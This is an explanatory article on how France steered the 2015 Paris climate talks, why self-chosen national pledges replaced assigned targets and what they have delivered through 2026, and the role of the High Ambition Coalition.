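Ministers from small countries were limited in what they could do because they have little influence over large ones. At one point Sundtoft and Fletcher told the presidency that a text acceptable to all would have to drop the more ambitious temperature option. Fabius strongly advised them to keep it in. France then privately lobbied the strongest opponents, including three G20 members. The process still needed the influence of a large host, but the pairs let France use that influence in a setting that looked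 fairer and have someone else announce the results.

The presidency also gave jobs to people with a reputation for being difficult. Salerno led the talks on the preamble, which sets out the agreement's aims and principles, and a Bolivian led talks on another subject. ALBA governments held more than their share of such posts. An interviewee called these appointments a "stroke of genius". A delegate who has to find a compromise learns what other governments can accept, and will look foolish if the whole agreement fails.

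The risk was modest in Salerno's case because a preamble normally creates no obligations. Her good mood in Paris cannot have been entirely due to the French, since she had already been cooperative in Cancún. But Gonda reports that she and Gurdial Singh Nijar, the Malaysian spokesman for a hard-line group of developing countries, became less fierce as they met Fabius and Tubiana day after day.

The "indaba" was partly a gesture to South Africa, another potential opponent. An indaba is a Zulu form of meeting where everyone may speak but a few people decide. South Africa had introduced it to the climate talks when it hosted them in Durban in 2011, and a South African chaired the largest bloc in Paris. Fabius ran two of these meetings at night, open to every government but not to observers. Walker and Biedenkopf's interviewees saw them as a way of bringing South Africa on board and did not credit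 them with any substantial progress.

The second indaba ran from midnight to five in the morning and was chaotic. Organisers announced smaller consultations, cancelled them and then confirmed them, and several groups had to share a room. Delegates asked the French what they hoped to achieve. But Gonda thinks that holding the meeting finally convinced delegates that nobody was writing the agreement elsewhere. Some countries had suggested that a few key governments meet separately that night, as the leaders had done in Copenhagen, but they withdrew the idea and Fabius held the open meeting instead.

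### How France got to write the draft

At the end of the first week, the working group handed its draft to the presidency, still full of brackets. Negotiators could continue from either a compilation of every government's proposals or a "bridging text" with compromise wording from the French and the people they had chosen to lead the talks. The parties agreed to work from the bridging text, although a negotiator told Walker and Biedenkopf that rejecting it "would have been usual practice".

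Six years earlier they had turned down a Danish draft without reading it. Walker and Biedenkopf explain the difference with a theory of trust from research on organisations, which they apply to the chairs of large conferences. Trust here means a willingness to make oneself vulnerable because one expects the other person to behave well. A government that lets a chair write the compromise is vulnerable in this sense, as the chair's wording will probably shape the final deal. According to the theory, the government looks for three things:

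- **Ability:** the chair knows the subject and the rules, and has put enough money and people into the job.
- **Integrity:** the chair is impartial and runs an open process in which the parties remain in charge.
- **Benevolence:** the chair seems to care about the other side's interests, beyond what the job demands.

Governments judge the first two with some detachment, from the chair's record. Benevolence depends more on personal relationships, which a chair has to start building long before the conference. Governments that see all three qualities will trust the chair and allow closed meetings, a draft text written by the chair and quick acceptance of the chair's proposals, none of which the formal rules guarantee. Together these let the chair mediate instead of just running the meeting.

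Trust also helps at the end of the talks, when a delegation may have only a few hours to judge a long text on dozens of linked subjects. That is too little time to work out exactly what it will gain or lose. Walker and Biedenkopf argue that delegations first check whether the text crosses one of their red lines. If it does not, they judge it by whether they trust the person who wrote it.

Walker and Biedenkopf compare two similar conferences, which shared a subject, a consensus rule and most of their parties. France even started at a disadvantage, because Copenhagen had given negotiators reason to distrust European hosts. But the interviews took place after Paris had succeeded, and people tend to judge a host more favorably after a success. Two cases also cannot separate the effect of trust from the effects of everything else that changed between 2009 and 2015. For example, the Paris bridging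 text was probably less frightening than the Danish text because governments had by then chosen their own emission pledges.

Delegates' actions at the time are better evidence than their later recollections. They accepted the bridging text a week before anyone knew how the conference would end. On the morning of Tuesday 8 December, Tubiana sent her whole team to ask delegations whether they would support a presidency draft the next day, and whether they would say so in public. The replies were favourable, and when Fabius announced the plan that evening, the hall applauded, which one regular at these conferences had never heard before. Unlike the Danes, the French had made sure of support before they raised the question in public.

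### Three drafts in four days

The presidency published its first draft on Wednesday afternoon. It left about a dozen pairs of options for governments to choose between, all on politically sensitive points. Most technical matters had only one version left. Governments could reopen any of it but seldom did.

Thursday night's draft halved the number of options and surprised delegates. It favoured developing countries on money, setting $100 billion a year as a minimum and providing for regular increases, with no brackets around either point. John Kerry, the US secretary of state, complained in the indaba that the draft was "a monument to differentiation", meaning that it gave rich and poor countries very different duties. According to Gonda, France did this deliberately. Delegates expected a European host to side with rich countries, so France moved the other way, hoping that developing countries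 would accept stronger climate goals in return. Once those goals looked safe, the final draft moved the passages on money back towards the centre.

Accounts of these tactics do not quite match. One of Walker's interviewees remembered the penultimate draft as intentionally modest, to reassure the countries that wanted a weaker agreement, while Gonda remembers it as bolder than anyone had expected. The accounts may differ because governments focused on different paragraphs.

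A planned surprise is hard to reconcile with a promise of "no surprises". The French would answer that the promise concerned the method. Governments knew when each draft would appear and that it would draw on the consultations, but not what it would contain. Governments also had time to complain about each draft before the next one appeared. Gonda's interviewees thought that a single take-it-or-leave-it text would have pleased nobody, and that two drafts would have been too few to find the right balance. The French needed staff who could write a new text from a night of complaints, and a good deal of help from the secretariat.

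### Closed rooms in both cities

With the talks behind schedule near the end of the second week, Fabius asked negotiators to continue behind closed doors, and they did. Over the last two days, the French settled the remaining disputes in private with the few governments most concerned and kept the main compromises secret until the end.

Both hosts met selected governments in private and wrote their own compromise. The private meetings in Paris were no more transparent than the closed group that developing countries had refused to allow the Danish hosts in Copenhagen, yet most of Walker and Biedenkopf's interviewees described the Paris process as transparent and inclusive.

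Timing accounts for some of this. The Danes held secret consultations before the conference, when most governments had not yet had a chance to influence the text, whereas France waited until everyone had spoken many times. The Danes had also shown their draft to a few powers early, while in Paris no government was supposed to see a new version before the others. Walker suggests that these delegates cared more about being properly heard than about being able to watch every meeting. That fits the evidence, although delegates were also tired, close to a deal and short of time, and might have forgiven more than usual.

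The process mainly disadvantaged those outside the negotiating rooms. A small delegation could no longer follow how the presidency was trading one country's demand against another's, or tell whether its own had survived. Only the French and the secretariat knew what the whole agreement looked like.

### "Shall", "should" and Nicaragua

At 11:30 a.m. on Saturday 12 December, Fabius told the conference that the final text was ready. He described its main points, and Ban and the French president, François Hollande, urged delegates to finish the job. The delegates stood and applauded for ten minutes. None of the delegations had seen the text, which went online two hours later. One negotiator thought that the room would have adopted it there and then.

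Kerry then telephoned Fabius about one word in the final text. It said that developed countries "shall" continue to take the lead by cutting their total emissions, where an earlier version had said "should". In a treaty, "shall" creates a legal duty, while "should" only expresses an expectation. A legal duty to cut emissions would have needed the approval of a hostile US Senate, so this one "shall" would have kept the United States out. The final text used "shall" 143 times and "should" 40 times, according to the World Economic Forum's article.

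The French said that an overworked secretariat had made a mistake. If so, they could correct "shall" as a typographical error. A substantive change would have reopened the text, and any of nearly 200 governments could then have asked for its own changes. But the Group of 77 and China wanted to keep "shall". The organisers cut the live broadcast, the podium stood empty, and rumours spread through the hall.

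The French asked the Chinese delegation to help mediate. Fabius joined the discussion in a small room and, according to his memoirs, told the negotiators, "I trust you and I believe you trust me." When the plenary resumed, the organisers read out a short list of corrections, including "should". Nobody complained, and Fabius brought down the gavel.

It remains unclear whether the "shall" was a slip. In *Negotiating the Paris Agreement*, Jepsen, Lundgren and colleagues collected accounts from people on all sides of the talks, and they warn that insiders describe this incident differently. Fabius credits the trust his team had built over months, though he has an interest in that explanation. Trust in the chair alone was not enough, because the Group of 77 held out until China stepped in. Self-interest must also have played a large part, since every delegate could see that the agreement would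 lose the United States if they insisted on the word. Their trust in Fabius made it easier for them to accept a convenient explanation without asking many questions.

The other danger was Nicaragua, which had threatened to block the agreement, as it had helped to do in Copenhagen. According to Walker and Biedenkopf, Fabius and his allies, including Mxakato-Diseko, persuaded its delegation to hold back its objection until after the adoption. Depledge writes that Fabius did not acknowledge Nicaragua's request to speak. Both accounts may be true, as an objection made after the adoption could not block the agreement. In Copenhagen, delegates banged their nameplates when Rasmussen ignored their requests to speak, but delegates in Paris cheered after Fabius did something similar.

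### Inclusion, or the appearance of it?

Gonda writes that perceptions of the presidency mattered almost more than its actions, and much of what he describes supports a cynical reading. The French pavilion was closely guarded, and staff removed people who loitered. Staff were also told to prefer paper to email and to leave nothing lying about. Walker's interviewees spoke of an "atmosphere of transparency", although the last two days of the process were secret. Interviewees thought the indabas achieved little beyond letting people speak. The final text received a standing ovation before anyone could read it.

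There is also good evidence that governments influenced the result. Tørstad quotes a negotiator who said that countries "could recognise their own formulations in the final agreement". The presidency traced the origins of each draft so delegations could see where their proposals had gone. It changed the text after each round of complaints, and some of those changes went against its usual partners, as Kerry's outburst showed. It also sought to learn every government's pink lines, which would have been unnecessary if it had cared only about appearances.

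France seems to have shared influence widely but kept control of the drafting. Governments could affect the wording by telling the presidency what they needed, but they could not see how it weighed their needs against those of others, so they had to take the fairness of the result largely on trust.

The French used that control to push for a more ambitious agreement, though they were impartial between the blocs, or at least persuaded the blocs that they were. Where governments could have accepted either of two options, the presidency tended to pick the more ambitious one. One interviewee described it as a choice between "a high equilibrium and a low equilibrium", and others thought a weaker agreement would have been safer to propose. The parties had never given France a mandate to favour ambitious options, but they accepted it because the text stayed within their red lines and because, by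 that Saturday, hardly any of them wanted to go home without an agreement.

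## Why did national pledges replace assigned targets, and what have they delivered?

By the time the French presidency started drafting in Paris, nearly every government had chosen and published its own emissions target, so the presidency did not have to settle how much each country would cut. In Copenhagen, that question was still open when the heads of government arrived. Some of the calm that delegates credited to Fabius and Tubiana therefore came from governments' decision two years earlier, under another host, to set their own targets.

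### Why governments stopped assigning targets

For the Kyoto Protocol, industrialised countries bargained over one another's emissions targets. The treaty listed each target, so a government had to defend its own and accept everyone else's. To repeat this for all large emitters, governments needed a principle for dividing the work among nearly 200 countries. Counting past emissions puts most of the burden on Europe and North America. Counting current emissions shifts much of it to China, and counting emissions per person gives India a small share. Each method is defensible, and governments tended to prefer the one that gave them the smallest share. Brun, drawing on research by Kallbekken, Sælen and Underdal, points out that a contribution one country considers fair and ambitious can seem unjust and inadequate to another.

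The dispute was still going on in November 2026, when negotiators at COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, were working on a draft that blamed rich countries for past emissions. According to that draft, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), developed countries have emitted about four fifths of all the carbon dioxide the world could ever emit and still have an even chance of holding warming to 1.5°C.

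Under the consensus rule, any country could object to its own target or to a rival's. If targets are binding, a cautious government will either negotiate a lower one or stay out, as the United States did with Kyoto. Keeping targets only for the countries on the 1992 list would not have been enough, because global emissions had grown by more than 40 per cent since the 1990s, and most of that growth came from countries not on the list.

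### An old proposal comes back

The idea of national pledges predates the climate convention. Aykut, Morena and Foyer (2020), in *‘Incantatory’ governance*, trace it to July 1991, when the European Union wanted binding targets with dates for industrialised countries and the US administration called that approach rigid. Japan suggested "pledge and review" as a compromise, in which countries would submit voluntary plans and an international review would track whether they carried them out. Countries adopted the European approach in Kyoto in 1997.

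Voluntary action returned in 2007, when the Bali conference invited developing countries to propose measures that others could check. Supporters hoped these would gradually become binding commitments. Instead, rich countries also moved to choosing their own targets in Copenhagen.

At COP19 in Warsaw in 2013, the parties agreed that each country's effort under the next agreement would be a "nationally determined contribution", or NDC. A year later, at COP20 in Lima, they added that each pledge should go beyond what the country was already doing. Brun describes this principle as necessary because a country that sets its own target could otherwise promise nothing new.

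By the time the Paris climate conference opened, 186 of the 196 parties had submitted a pledge, about twice as many as around Copenhagen and Cancún. The secretariat later counted pledges from 189 countries, which accounted for 95.7 per cent of global emissions. A government risked little by taking part, since nobody could impose a target on it, and staying out would have been conspicuous once its neighbours had joined.

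Collecting the pledges beforehand also meant that no delegation could hold back its emission target until the last night in exchange for money or a change of wording. But the conference had no way to raise the pledges, which everyone knew added up to too little. Negotiators turned instead to rules that might strengthen later pledges. Fabius called these rules the "ambition mechanism".

### What the Paris Agreement requires

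The Paris Agreement is a treaty, and it is legally binding. The emission targets that countries set under it are not.

| Element | What the agreement provides | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge | Every party regularly prepares one, updates it and reports on it | Binding |
| Domestic action | Every party pursues measures with the aim of meeting its pledge | Binding, but only as a duty to try |
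| Size and content of the pledge | Each party decides | Not binding |
| Progression | Each new pledge "will" go beyond the current one | A stated expectation |
| "Highest possible ambition" | Each pledge "will" reflect it | A stated expectation |
| Global stocktake | The parties assess their progress every five years | Collective only; no verdict on any single country |

Lawyers say the Paris Agreement imposes obligations of conduct but not of result. A government that pledges to cut emissions by 30 per cent and manages only 10 has not broken the treaty if it submitted its pledge, adopted measures meant to achieve it and reported the shortfall. The treaty has no sanctions for missing a target, but reporting makes the failure visible, and supporters of the design expect voters and campaigners at home to press the government to keep its pledge. That expectation seems reasonable in a democracy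 with an active press, but less so elsewhere.

Several parties in Paris resisted progression, the requirement that each new pledge go further than the last. They had accepted it in Lima for the first pledges, but they thought extending it to all future rounds would interfere with decisions that belonged to later governments. Others feared that governments required to promise more every five years would have a reason to start low and leave themselves room.

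Before the conference, only Switzerland and Norway clearly favoured the phrase "highest possible ambition". It entered the Paris Agreement because developing and developed countries read it differently. Developing countries took it to mean that the most capable economies would continue to lead, while developed countries took it as a promise of best efforts from everyone, including large economies that had never before offered a numerical target. The treaty does not require anyone to show that a pledge meets this standard, nor does it say how to measure it.

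Countries have made pledges on a five-year cycle since 2020, with a stocktake two years before each new round. The first stocktake ended in 2023, in time to inform the pledges due in 2025, and the second is due in 2028. The parties measure their progress against the agreement's goal of holding warming well below 2°C while trying to limit it to 1.5°C. They also agreed to aim for global emissions to peak as soon as possible, and for emissions and removals to balance in the second half of the century. Many governments wanted to set a year for the balance, and some also wanted one for the peak, but the parties could not agree on either.

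Large developing countries were wary of the stocktake too, because they saw it as a threat to their sovereignty. They accepted it only after its supporters stressed that it would be collective. The parties can therefore use it to conclude that the world is doing too little, but not that the pledge of a particular country, such as Saudi Arabia or Australia, is too small. Although Brun helped broker these provisions and so has some reason to think well of them, he concedes that the conflict between participation and ambition is "not fully resolved".

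### A worked example with ten countries

A weak agreement with many members can cut emissions more than a strong one with few. Suppose ten countries each emit 10 units, 100 in all. If three of them join a treaty that requires a 40 per cent cut, each cuts 4 units and total emissions fall by 12. If all ten instead join a pledge system and meet pledges that average 15 per cent, total emissions fall by 15.

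The margin is thin, and it depends on numbers that nobody knows in advance. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Treaty saves | Pledges save |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 12 | 15 |
| A fourth country joins the treaty | 16 | 15 |
| The treaty's three members produce half of all emissions | 20 | 15 |
| A third of the pledged cuts would have happened anyway | 12 | 10 |
| One member leaves each system | 8 | 13.5 |

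The number of countries that would accept the treaty matters most. If strong pressure or trade penalties could bring in just one more country, the treaty would do better. How much the members emit also matters, since a treaty among the three biggest emitters could achieve more than a pledge system with a hundred small emitters.

To beat the treaty, the pledged cuts must average more than 12 per cent, measured against what the countries would have emitted without any agreement. A government adds nothing by pledging a cut it already expected from closing old coal plants. The example also assumes full compliance with both the treaty and the pledges, although only the treaty's cuts are binding.

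The case for pledges is stronger if they grow. If every country adds 5 percentage points in each round, the saving rises to 20 units after one further round and 25 after two. It would still take five rounds, or 25 years, for all ten countries to reach the 40 per cent that the treaty required at once. Carbon dioxide accumulates in the air, so the extra emissions in those years do lasting damage. If the pledges stay at 15 per cent, the system has only its small initial advantage.

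In one respect, the example makes treaties look better than they have been in practice. Kyoto's members accepted an average cut of only 5 per cent, so the assigned targets that governments managed to negotiate were low as well as few.

### Warming projections since 2015

Before the Paris climate conference, Climate Action Tracker, a consortium of research groups, estimated that warming would be limited to about 2.7°C by 2100 if countries fully delivered on their pledges. It expected 3.6°C under the policies then in force. Brun reports both figures and notes that other studies projected more warming.

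The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes its own warming estimates each autumn. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) projected 2.3 to 2.5°C if governments met their pledges, down from 2.6 to 2.8°C a year earlier. A change of method accounted for 0.1°C of the improvement, and UNEP expected the American withdrawal to cancel another 0.1°C. Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reported that the estimate was back up to 2.6°C in October 2026. A month later, Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) gave the same figure for targets up to 2035.

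| Estimate | Warming by 2100 on current policies | If governments meet their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Climate Action Tracker, 2015, cited by Brun | 3.6°C | 2.7°C |
| UNEP, 2024, cited by UNEP in 2025 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C |
| UNEP, 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| UNEP, October 2026, cited by Al-Monitor | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |
| Climate Action Tracker, November 2026 | 2.7°C | 2.6°C |

Climate Action Tracker's projection of warming under current policies has fallen by 0.9°C in eleven years, to the level that the first pledges implied in 2015. Its projection under the pledges themselves has fallen by only 0.1°C. Its methods have probably changed in that time. Governments have therefore gone a long way towards doing what they first promised, but they have promised little more since, even though the rule of progression was supposed to ensure that they promised more.

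Most of the improvement is also several years old. The tracker says collective action has stalled for five years, with good and bad policies cancelling each other out. Its estimate falls to 2.1°C when it includes governments' binding long-term targets, but many of those are due decades after today's leaders will have left office.

The tracker also hides some very weak pledges, because when a country's target allows more emissions than its policies will probably produce, it uses the policy figure instead. Such targets seem to be common. In a thread on UNEP's latest findings, Rogelj (2026), the climate scientist Joeri Rogelj wrote that countries on track for their targets have typically set ones much weaker than current trends imply. This looks like the gaming that some negotiators feared in Paris, but it might also be caution, since officials dislike missing a public target.

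### Emissions and the remaining gap

The newest pledges fall far short of what the temperature goal requires. UNEP's summary of its 2026 findings, which Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reprints, compares them with emissions in 2025:

| Cut from 2025 levels | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| New pledges, fully delivered | 5–8% | 11–15% |
| Needed for a good chance of staying below 2°C | 11% | 24% |
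| Needed to return to 1.5°C by 2100 after the smallest possible overshoot | 18% | 45% |

UNEP has dropped scenarios that keep warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot. Its lowest remaining scenario peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C of warming and depends on removing roughly 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century.

The climate secretariat's own estimate is more pessimistic. Muser Press' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026), an Agence France-Presse story, reports that pledges from 154 countries would cut emissions 6 per cent by 2035. The figure rises to 9 per cent if the countries also meet their conditional targets, which usually depend on foreign money. A year earlier the secretariat had estimated 10 per cent, but it had to guess at many missing pledges and still included the United States. The secretariat's figures are not directly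 comparable with UNEP's, partly because the 60 per cent cut that scientists use as a benchmark is measured from 2019, when emissions were lower than in 2025.

Greenhouse gas emissions grew by 1.7 per cent a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8 per cent a year after that, which gives the pledge system some support. The slowdown seems to have been larger than the secretariat expected in 2015 and 2016, when it estimated that the first pledges would slow growth by about a third, although the periods compared differ slightly. But emissions still stood at 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others added 7.2 billion.

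It is very hard to say how much of the slowdown the Paris Agreement caused. UNEP finds evidence that climate policies have reduced emissions, and reports that solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. Cheap solar panels would have spread to some extent without any treaty, but governments that had promised to cut emissions subsidised some of the early demand that made the panels cheap.

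### A missed deadline and two American exits

Submitting a pledge is one of the few things the Paris Agreement makes compulsory. The third round of pledges, with targets for 2035, was due on 10 February 2025, but only 13 of the 195 parties met the deadline (Dunne, 2025, *95% of countries miss UN deadline to submit 2035 climate pledges*). The countries that missed it produce 83 per cent of global emissions, and they faced no consequences.

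Simon Stiell, the UN climate chief, set a new deadline of the end of September so that the secretariat could include late pledges in its yearly report. After a UN climate summit in New York that month, two-thirds of countries still had not submitted pledges, including India, Indonesia and Mexico, according to Dunne and Nam's *Half of global emissions covered by 2035 climate pledges*. Few governments had strengthened their earlier pledges either. Carbon Brief's *UNEP*, an article on the 2025 gap figures, reports that 13 countries with less than 1 per cent of global emissions had updated their targets for 2030.

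Most governments eventually complied. By 9 November 2026 the number of new pledges had reached 163, according to the Antalya draft. The duty to submit evidently has some force, but many governments do not treat the deadline as binding. Late pledges do some harm because other governments cannot consider them when writing their own.

The United States, the world's second-largest emitter, is the only country to have left the Paris Agreement, and it has left twice (Schonhardt 2026, *So long, Paris*). Donald Trump announced the first exit in June 2017. A party must wait three years after joining before it can give notice, and its exit takes effect a year after that, so the United States was not out until 4 November 2020 (21st Century Chronicle). The Biden administration rejoined on 19 February 2021 and promised to cut emissions by 50 to 52 per cent (Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program).

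On 27 January 2025, Trump again gave notice that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. The three-year bar had expired by then, so the United States was out a year later (United Nations, *United States of America*, 2025). On 27 February 2026, the US government also gave notice that it would leave the climate convention, with effect from 27 February 2027 (United Nations, *United States of America*, 2026). Only members of the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement, so a future president who wanted to return would have to rejoin both.

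The Paris Agreement's light legal form let Barack Obama join without a Senate vote. Trump needed only a letter to withdraw from it, but the same was true of the climate convention, which the Senate had approved in 1992. A stricter treaty might therefore have been no harder for the United States to leave, and the United States would probably never have joined it.

Climate Action Tracker estimates that removing the American pledge and long-term target adds 0.06 to 0.07°C to projected warming. UNEP's similar figure uses the tracker's data, so it doesn't independently confirm the estimate. The increase is fairly small because other countries' pledges still stand. The estimate leaves out any warming that results from other governments feeling less pressure to keep their pledges, and that effect may be larger.

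### Free riding and "incantatory" governance

The main theoretical objection to self-chosen pledges is free riding. Each country benefits from other countries' emissions cuts whether or not it makes any itself. In the earlier example of ten countries, if avoiding a unit of emissions costs 1 (in some unit of money) and brings each country a benefit of 0.3, the ten together gain 3, so the cut is worth making. But the country that pays for it gets back only 0.3, a net loss of 0.7. If the other nine each cut a unit, the tenth does best by cutting nothing. It may sign up, pledge what it would have done anyway and collect the benefits.

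Assigned targets are meant to prevent free-riding by making each country's cut conditional on the others'. The Paris Agreement does not solve this problem, as Brun acknowledges. Governments can follow its rules and still free-ride by making weak pledges, and the stocktake will not single them out.

Its defenders dispute the sums. Aykut and colleagues describe an argument by the political scientist Thomas Hale that climate action often benefits the countries that move first and becomes cheaper as more join in. In the example, if widespread use of solar power cuts the cost of avoiding a unit of emissions from 1 to 0.2, each country gains from cutting emissions whatever the others do. An agreement then mainly has to get enough countries started. This theory fits the rapid growth of solar and wind well, but it fits much worse in sectors where clean technology remains expensive and in countries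 that depend on oil sales.

This theory relies heavily on expectations. Tubiana called the agreement a "self-fulfilling prophecy". If investors believe that the world is giving up fossil fuels, they will put money into wind farms instead of coal plants, which will help make the belief true. Aykut and colleagues call this an "incantatory" system of governance, after the repeated words of a ritual. They argue that the architects of the Paris Agreement treat speeches, slogans and staged announcements as instruments of policy, on a level with rules and institutions.

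They give an example from COP23 in Bonn in November 2017, five months after Trump announced the first American exit. They write that his decision paralysed the official talks. A few hundred metres away, a coalition of American cities, states and companies was promising to meet the national target without the federal government. Such promises may keep investors confident, but a city cannot regulate a national power market, and applause for them doesn't show how much the coalition will cut carbon dioxide emissions.

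The paper is less hostile than its title suggests. The three researchers say they do not mean to call the approach ineffective. They base their argument on observing conferences and reading what the system's supporters wrote, and did not set out to measure emissions. Warming projections are a better guide to whether the words worked, and the evidence from them is mixed. Policies improved a good deal after 2015 and then stopped improving, while the conferences and announcements went on as before.

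The best defence of the pledges is that no stronger agreement was available that included the large emitters. Binding targets for all countries had failed before Copenhagen, and the second round of Kyoto targets took legal effect only on the last day of that round. A weak agreement that included China, India and the United States was an improvement. Bill Hare, who heads the think tank Climate Analytics, credits the Paris Agreement with having "helped steer countries' policies and public expectations" (quoted in e-mc2.gr's *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*). His praise carries some weight because Climate Analytics helps produce Climate Action Tracker, whose reports are critical of governments.

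The defence is weaker on what should happen next. In the early 1990s, supporters of pledge and review could present it as a first step towards firmer commitments. Aykut and colleagues find this less plausible today, because voluntary arrangements have spread through international politics and few governments still regard them as temporary. Pledges were meant to become more ambitious even if they never became binding, but their combined ambition has hardly increased since 2015, partly because the United States withdrew its own.

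Governments can still use the stocktake to push for more. In the first stocktake, at COP28, they agreed to move away from fossil fuels, according to Climate Action Tracker. In Antalya three years later, the draft of 16 November would have requested that they revisit and strengthen their pledges before the second stocktake. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the Turkish and Australian presidency eventually proposed a pact without clear language on fossil fuels, and that the European Union, the United Kingdom and several vulnerable countries rejected it in the final hours.

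## What did the High Ambition Coalition do in Paris?

The High Ambition Coalition was an informal group of rich and poor countries, from blocs that usually opposed one another, that wanted a strong agreement, including rules meant to strengthen later pledges. Its members met privately for years, went public three days before the Paris climate conference ended, and got much of what they asked for. It is hard to say how much of this they caused, because many of the people who describe the coalition's influence belonged to it or worked for its members.

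### From Durban to Berlin

The coalition's origins go back to COP17 in Durban in 2011, where the European Union, the least developed countries and the small island states jointly pressed for a new agreement by 2015 (Hirsch 2016, *The Role of Alliances in International Climate Policy after Paris*). Their opponents could no longer appeal to the unity of developing countries, because the poorest had sided with Europe. In 2012, China, India, Saudi Arabia and others formed the Like-Minded Developing Countries to restore that unity.

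According to Brun, the idea of bringing together ministers from ambitious countries came from Connie Hedegaard, who had presided over most of the Copenhagen conference and was by then the EU's climate commissioner. From 2011, the European Commission and Norway usually paid for and co-chaired two such meetings a year. *The High Ambition Coalition* (Yamin, 2021) also traces the group to the Cartagena Dialogue, a forum of rich and poor countries that began in 2010. Yamin, who advised the Marshall Islands, says progressive countries in Copenhagen had been "stuck in silos within their own coalitions".

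A small group of ministers met in Berlin on 17 May 2015. Brun counts 13 parties but names only 12. Hedegaard's successor, Arias Cañete, adds Colombia and Chile in *EU Climate Commissioner*, which makes 14. Mary Robinson, then the UN's climate envoy, had advised the organisers to include a developing country in the leadership, so they invited the Marshall Islands, a group of coral atolls a few feet above the sea, to co-chair. The islands' foreign minister, Tony de Brum, then took over as convener and called further meetings in July, September and November.

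Arias Cañete and de Brum also travelled to recruit members. Arias Cañete went to Papua New Guinea, Morocco, Ecuador and Brazil, and he says the ministers attending in November represented more than 80 countries. After the conference he called the coalition "the masterplan of Europe and its allies", but the coalition says on its website that the Marshall Islands formed it. Brun's account suggests that Europeans built the group, with de Brum as a leader poor countries could trust.

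### The last week

On Sunday 6 December, halfway through the conference, ministers and envoys from about ten coalition members met for dinner in Paris. Ed King, who reconstructed the events for the news site Climate Home, writes that they feared the talks were heading for a weak deal. The dinner was the first full meeting the United States had attended, and its envoy, Todd Stern, came up with the coalition's name. The American request to join had surprised Arias Cañete, the EU's climate commissioner, because the United States had shown no flexibility on the group's main demands all year.

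Two days later the EU announced a common position with 79 African, Caribbean and Pacific countries. On 9 December, just after the presidency published its first draft, de Brum and other ministers presented the coalition to the press. It now included the United States. Hirsch wrote that the ministers announced a group of more than 90 countries. Murray, in *COP21*, put the number at 100 and reported that the coalition vowed to block any "minimalist" agreement.

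Brazil joined soon afterwards, the only member of BASIC, the bloc of big emerging economies, to do so. Arias Cañete and de Brum had courted Brazil's environment minister all year. New members had to join in person, with a handshake at the Marshallese delegation's office, rather than by email. Brun says more than a hundred countries supported the group's messages by the end.

The coalition's members walked into the final plenary together, wearing pieces of coconut husk that two women from the Marshallese delegation had made. Hirsch compares the scene to a triumphal march, staged before every government had accepted the agreement. He thinks the pictures of it made it almost impossible to object without looking like an enemy of climate protection.

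### How the group worked

Much of the coalition's work was drafting. Between the ministers' meetings, their lead negotiators aligned positions and wrote possible wording for the most contested points. When one of these points came up in Paris, the members could offer language that several rich and poor countries had already discussed.

Coalition members also supported one another in the negotiating rooms without saying that they had coordinated. If Grenada proposed five-year reviews, for example, Mexico, Norway and Angola could each speak in favour. Support from four different blocs looks like an emerging consensus, which chairs listen for. Brun says members did this before other parties realised it. That is probably why it worked, though it conflicted somewhat with the presidency's promise of "no surprises" for everyone.

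The coalition's poorest members made it harder for large emitters to speak for them. Some big developing countries had long wanted a short agreement with little guidance on future efforts, and Brun says they could no longer hide behind poorer ones. The chief negotiator of the least developed countries, an Angolan, stood beside de Brum at the press conference. Dialogue Earth reported that China, which had presented itself as a defender of the most vulnerable, privately supported Saudi Arabia and Venezuela on an issue central to small islands.

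The coalition gave the French presidency a reason to keep strong options in the draft, because a host that wants to look impartial cannot easily defend wording that few governments support. Fabius and Tubiana received constant informal briefings on the coalition's strength. Brazil's decision to join made it easier for them to keep five-yearly reviews and tougher reporting rules, which India and China were resisting.

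Fabius also chose coalition members as facilitators. Sundtoft and Fletcher, the ministers from Norway and Saint Lucia who led the talks on ambition, both came from the core group, and Sundtoft had co-chaired several of its meetings. Brun mentions this only in a footnote, but opponents had good reason to care about it. The two ministers did admit to Fabius that the stronger temperature goal lacked support, which a purely partisan chair would have been slow to do. The coalition evidently could not secure that goal without French lobbying.

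### The 1.5°C goal and its price

Small island states and the least developed countries wanted above all to limit warming to 1.5°C, since the 2°C limit from Copenhagen could leave low-lying islands under water. Many rich and poor countries opposed any mention of 1.5°C, and some oil producers were especially firm. The French draft of 9 December contained three versions of the goal: "below 2°C", "well below 2°C" and "below 1.5°C".

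That night the United States, the coalition's newest member, argued for a weaker goal than its partners wanted. In *Coalition led by EU and US a sham?*, Sethi reported for India's *Business Standard* that the United States asked in the closed indaba for wording between the first and second versions, and that the EU did not disagree. The conference adopted a stronger goal than the United States had requested.

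In return, rich countries wanted protection from claims for "loss and damage", the harm from climate change that people cannot prevent or adapt to, such as the loss of land to the sea. The small island states had campaigned on loss and damage for about 25 years, and their proposal came to include insurance, help with managing risk, and compensation. *Reading Between the Red Lines* (Burkett, 2016) explains that the island states insisted on a separate article on loss and damage. Rich countries would not accept an agreement that exposed them to liability, and the United States put this in writing during the indaba.

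As a compromise, Article 8 of the Paris Agreement deals with loss and damage separately from adaptation, but the accompanying decision states that the article "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation".

Brun and Burkett differ on what this clause was traded for. Brun says the United States and other rich countries accepted 1.5°C as an aspiration in exchange for it, while Burkett presents it as the concession that secured Article 8. Both are probably right, because the same governments were bargaining over both that week and each side would have judged the package as a whole.

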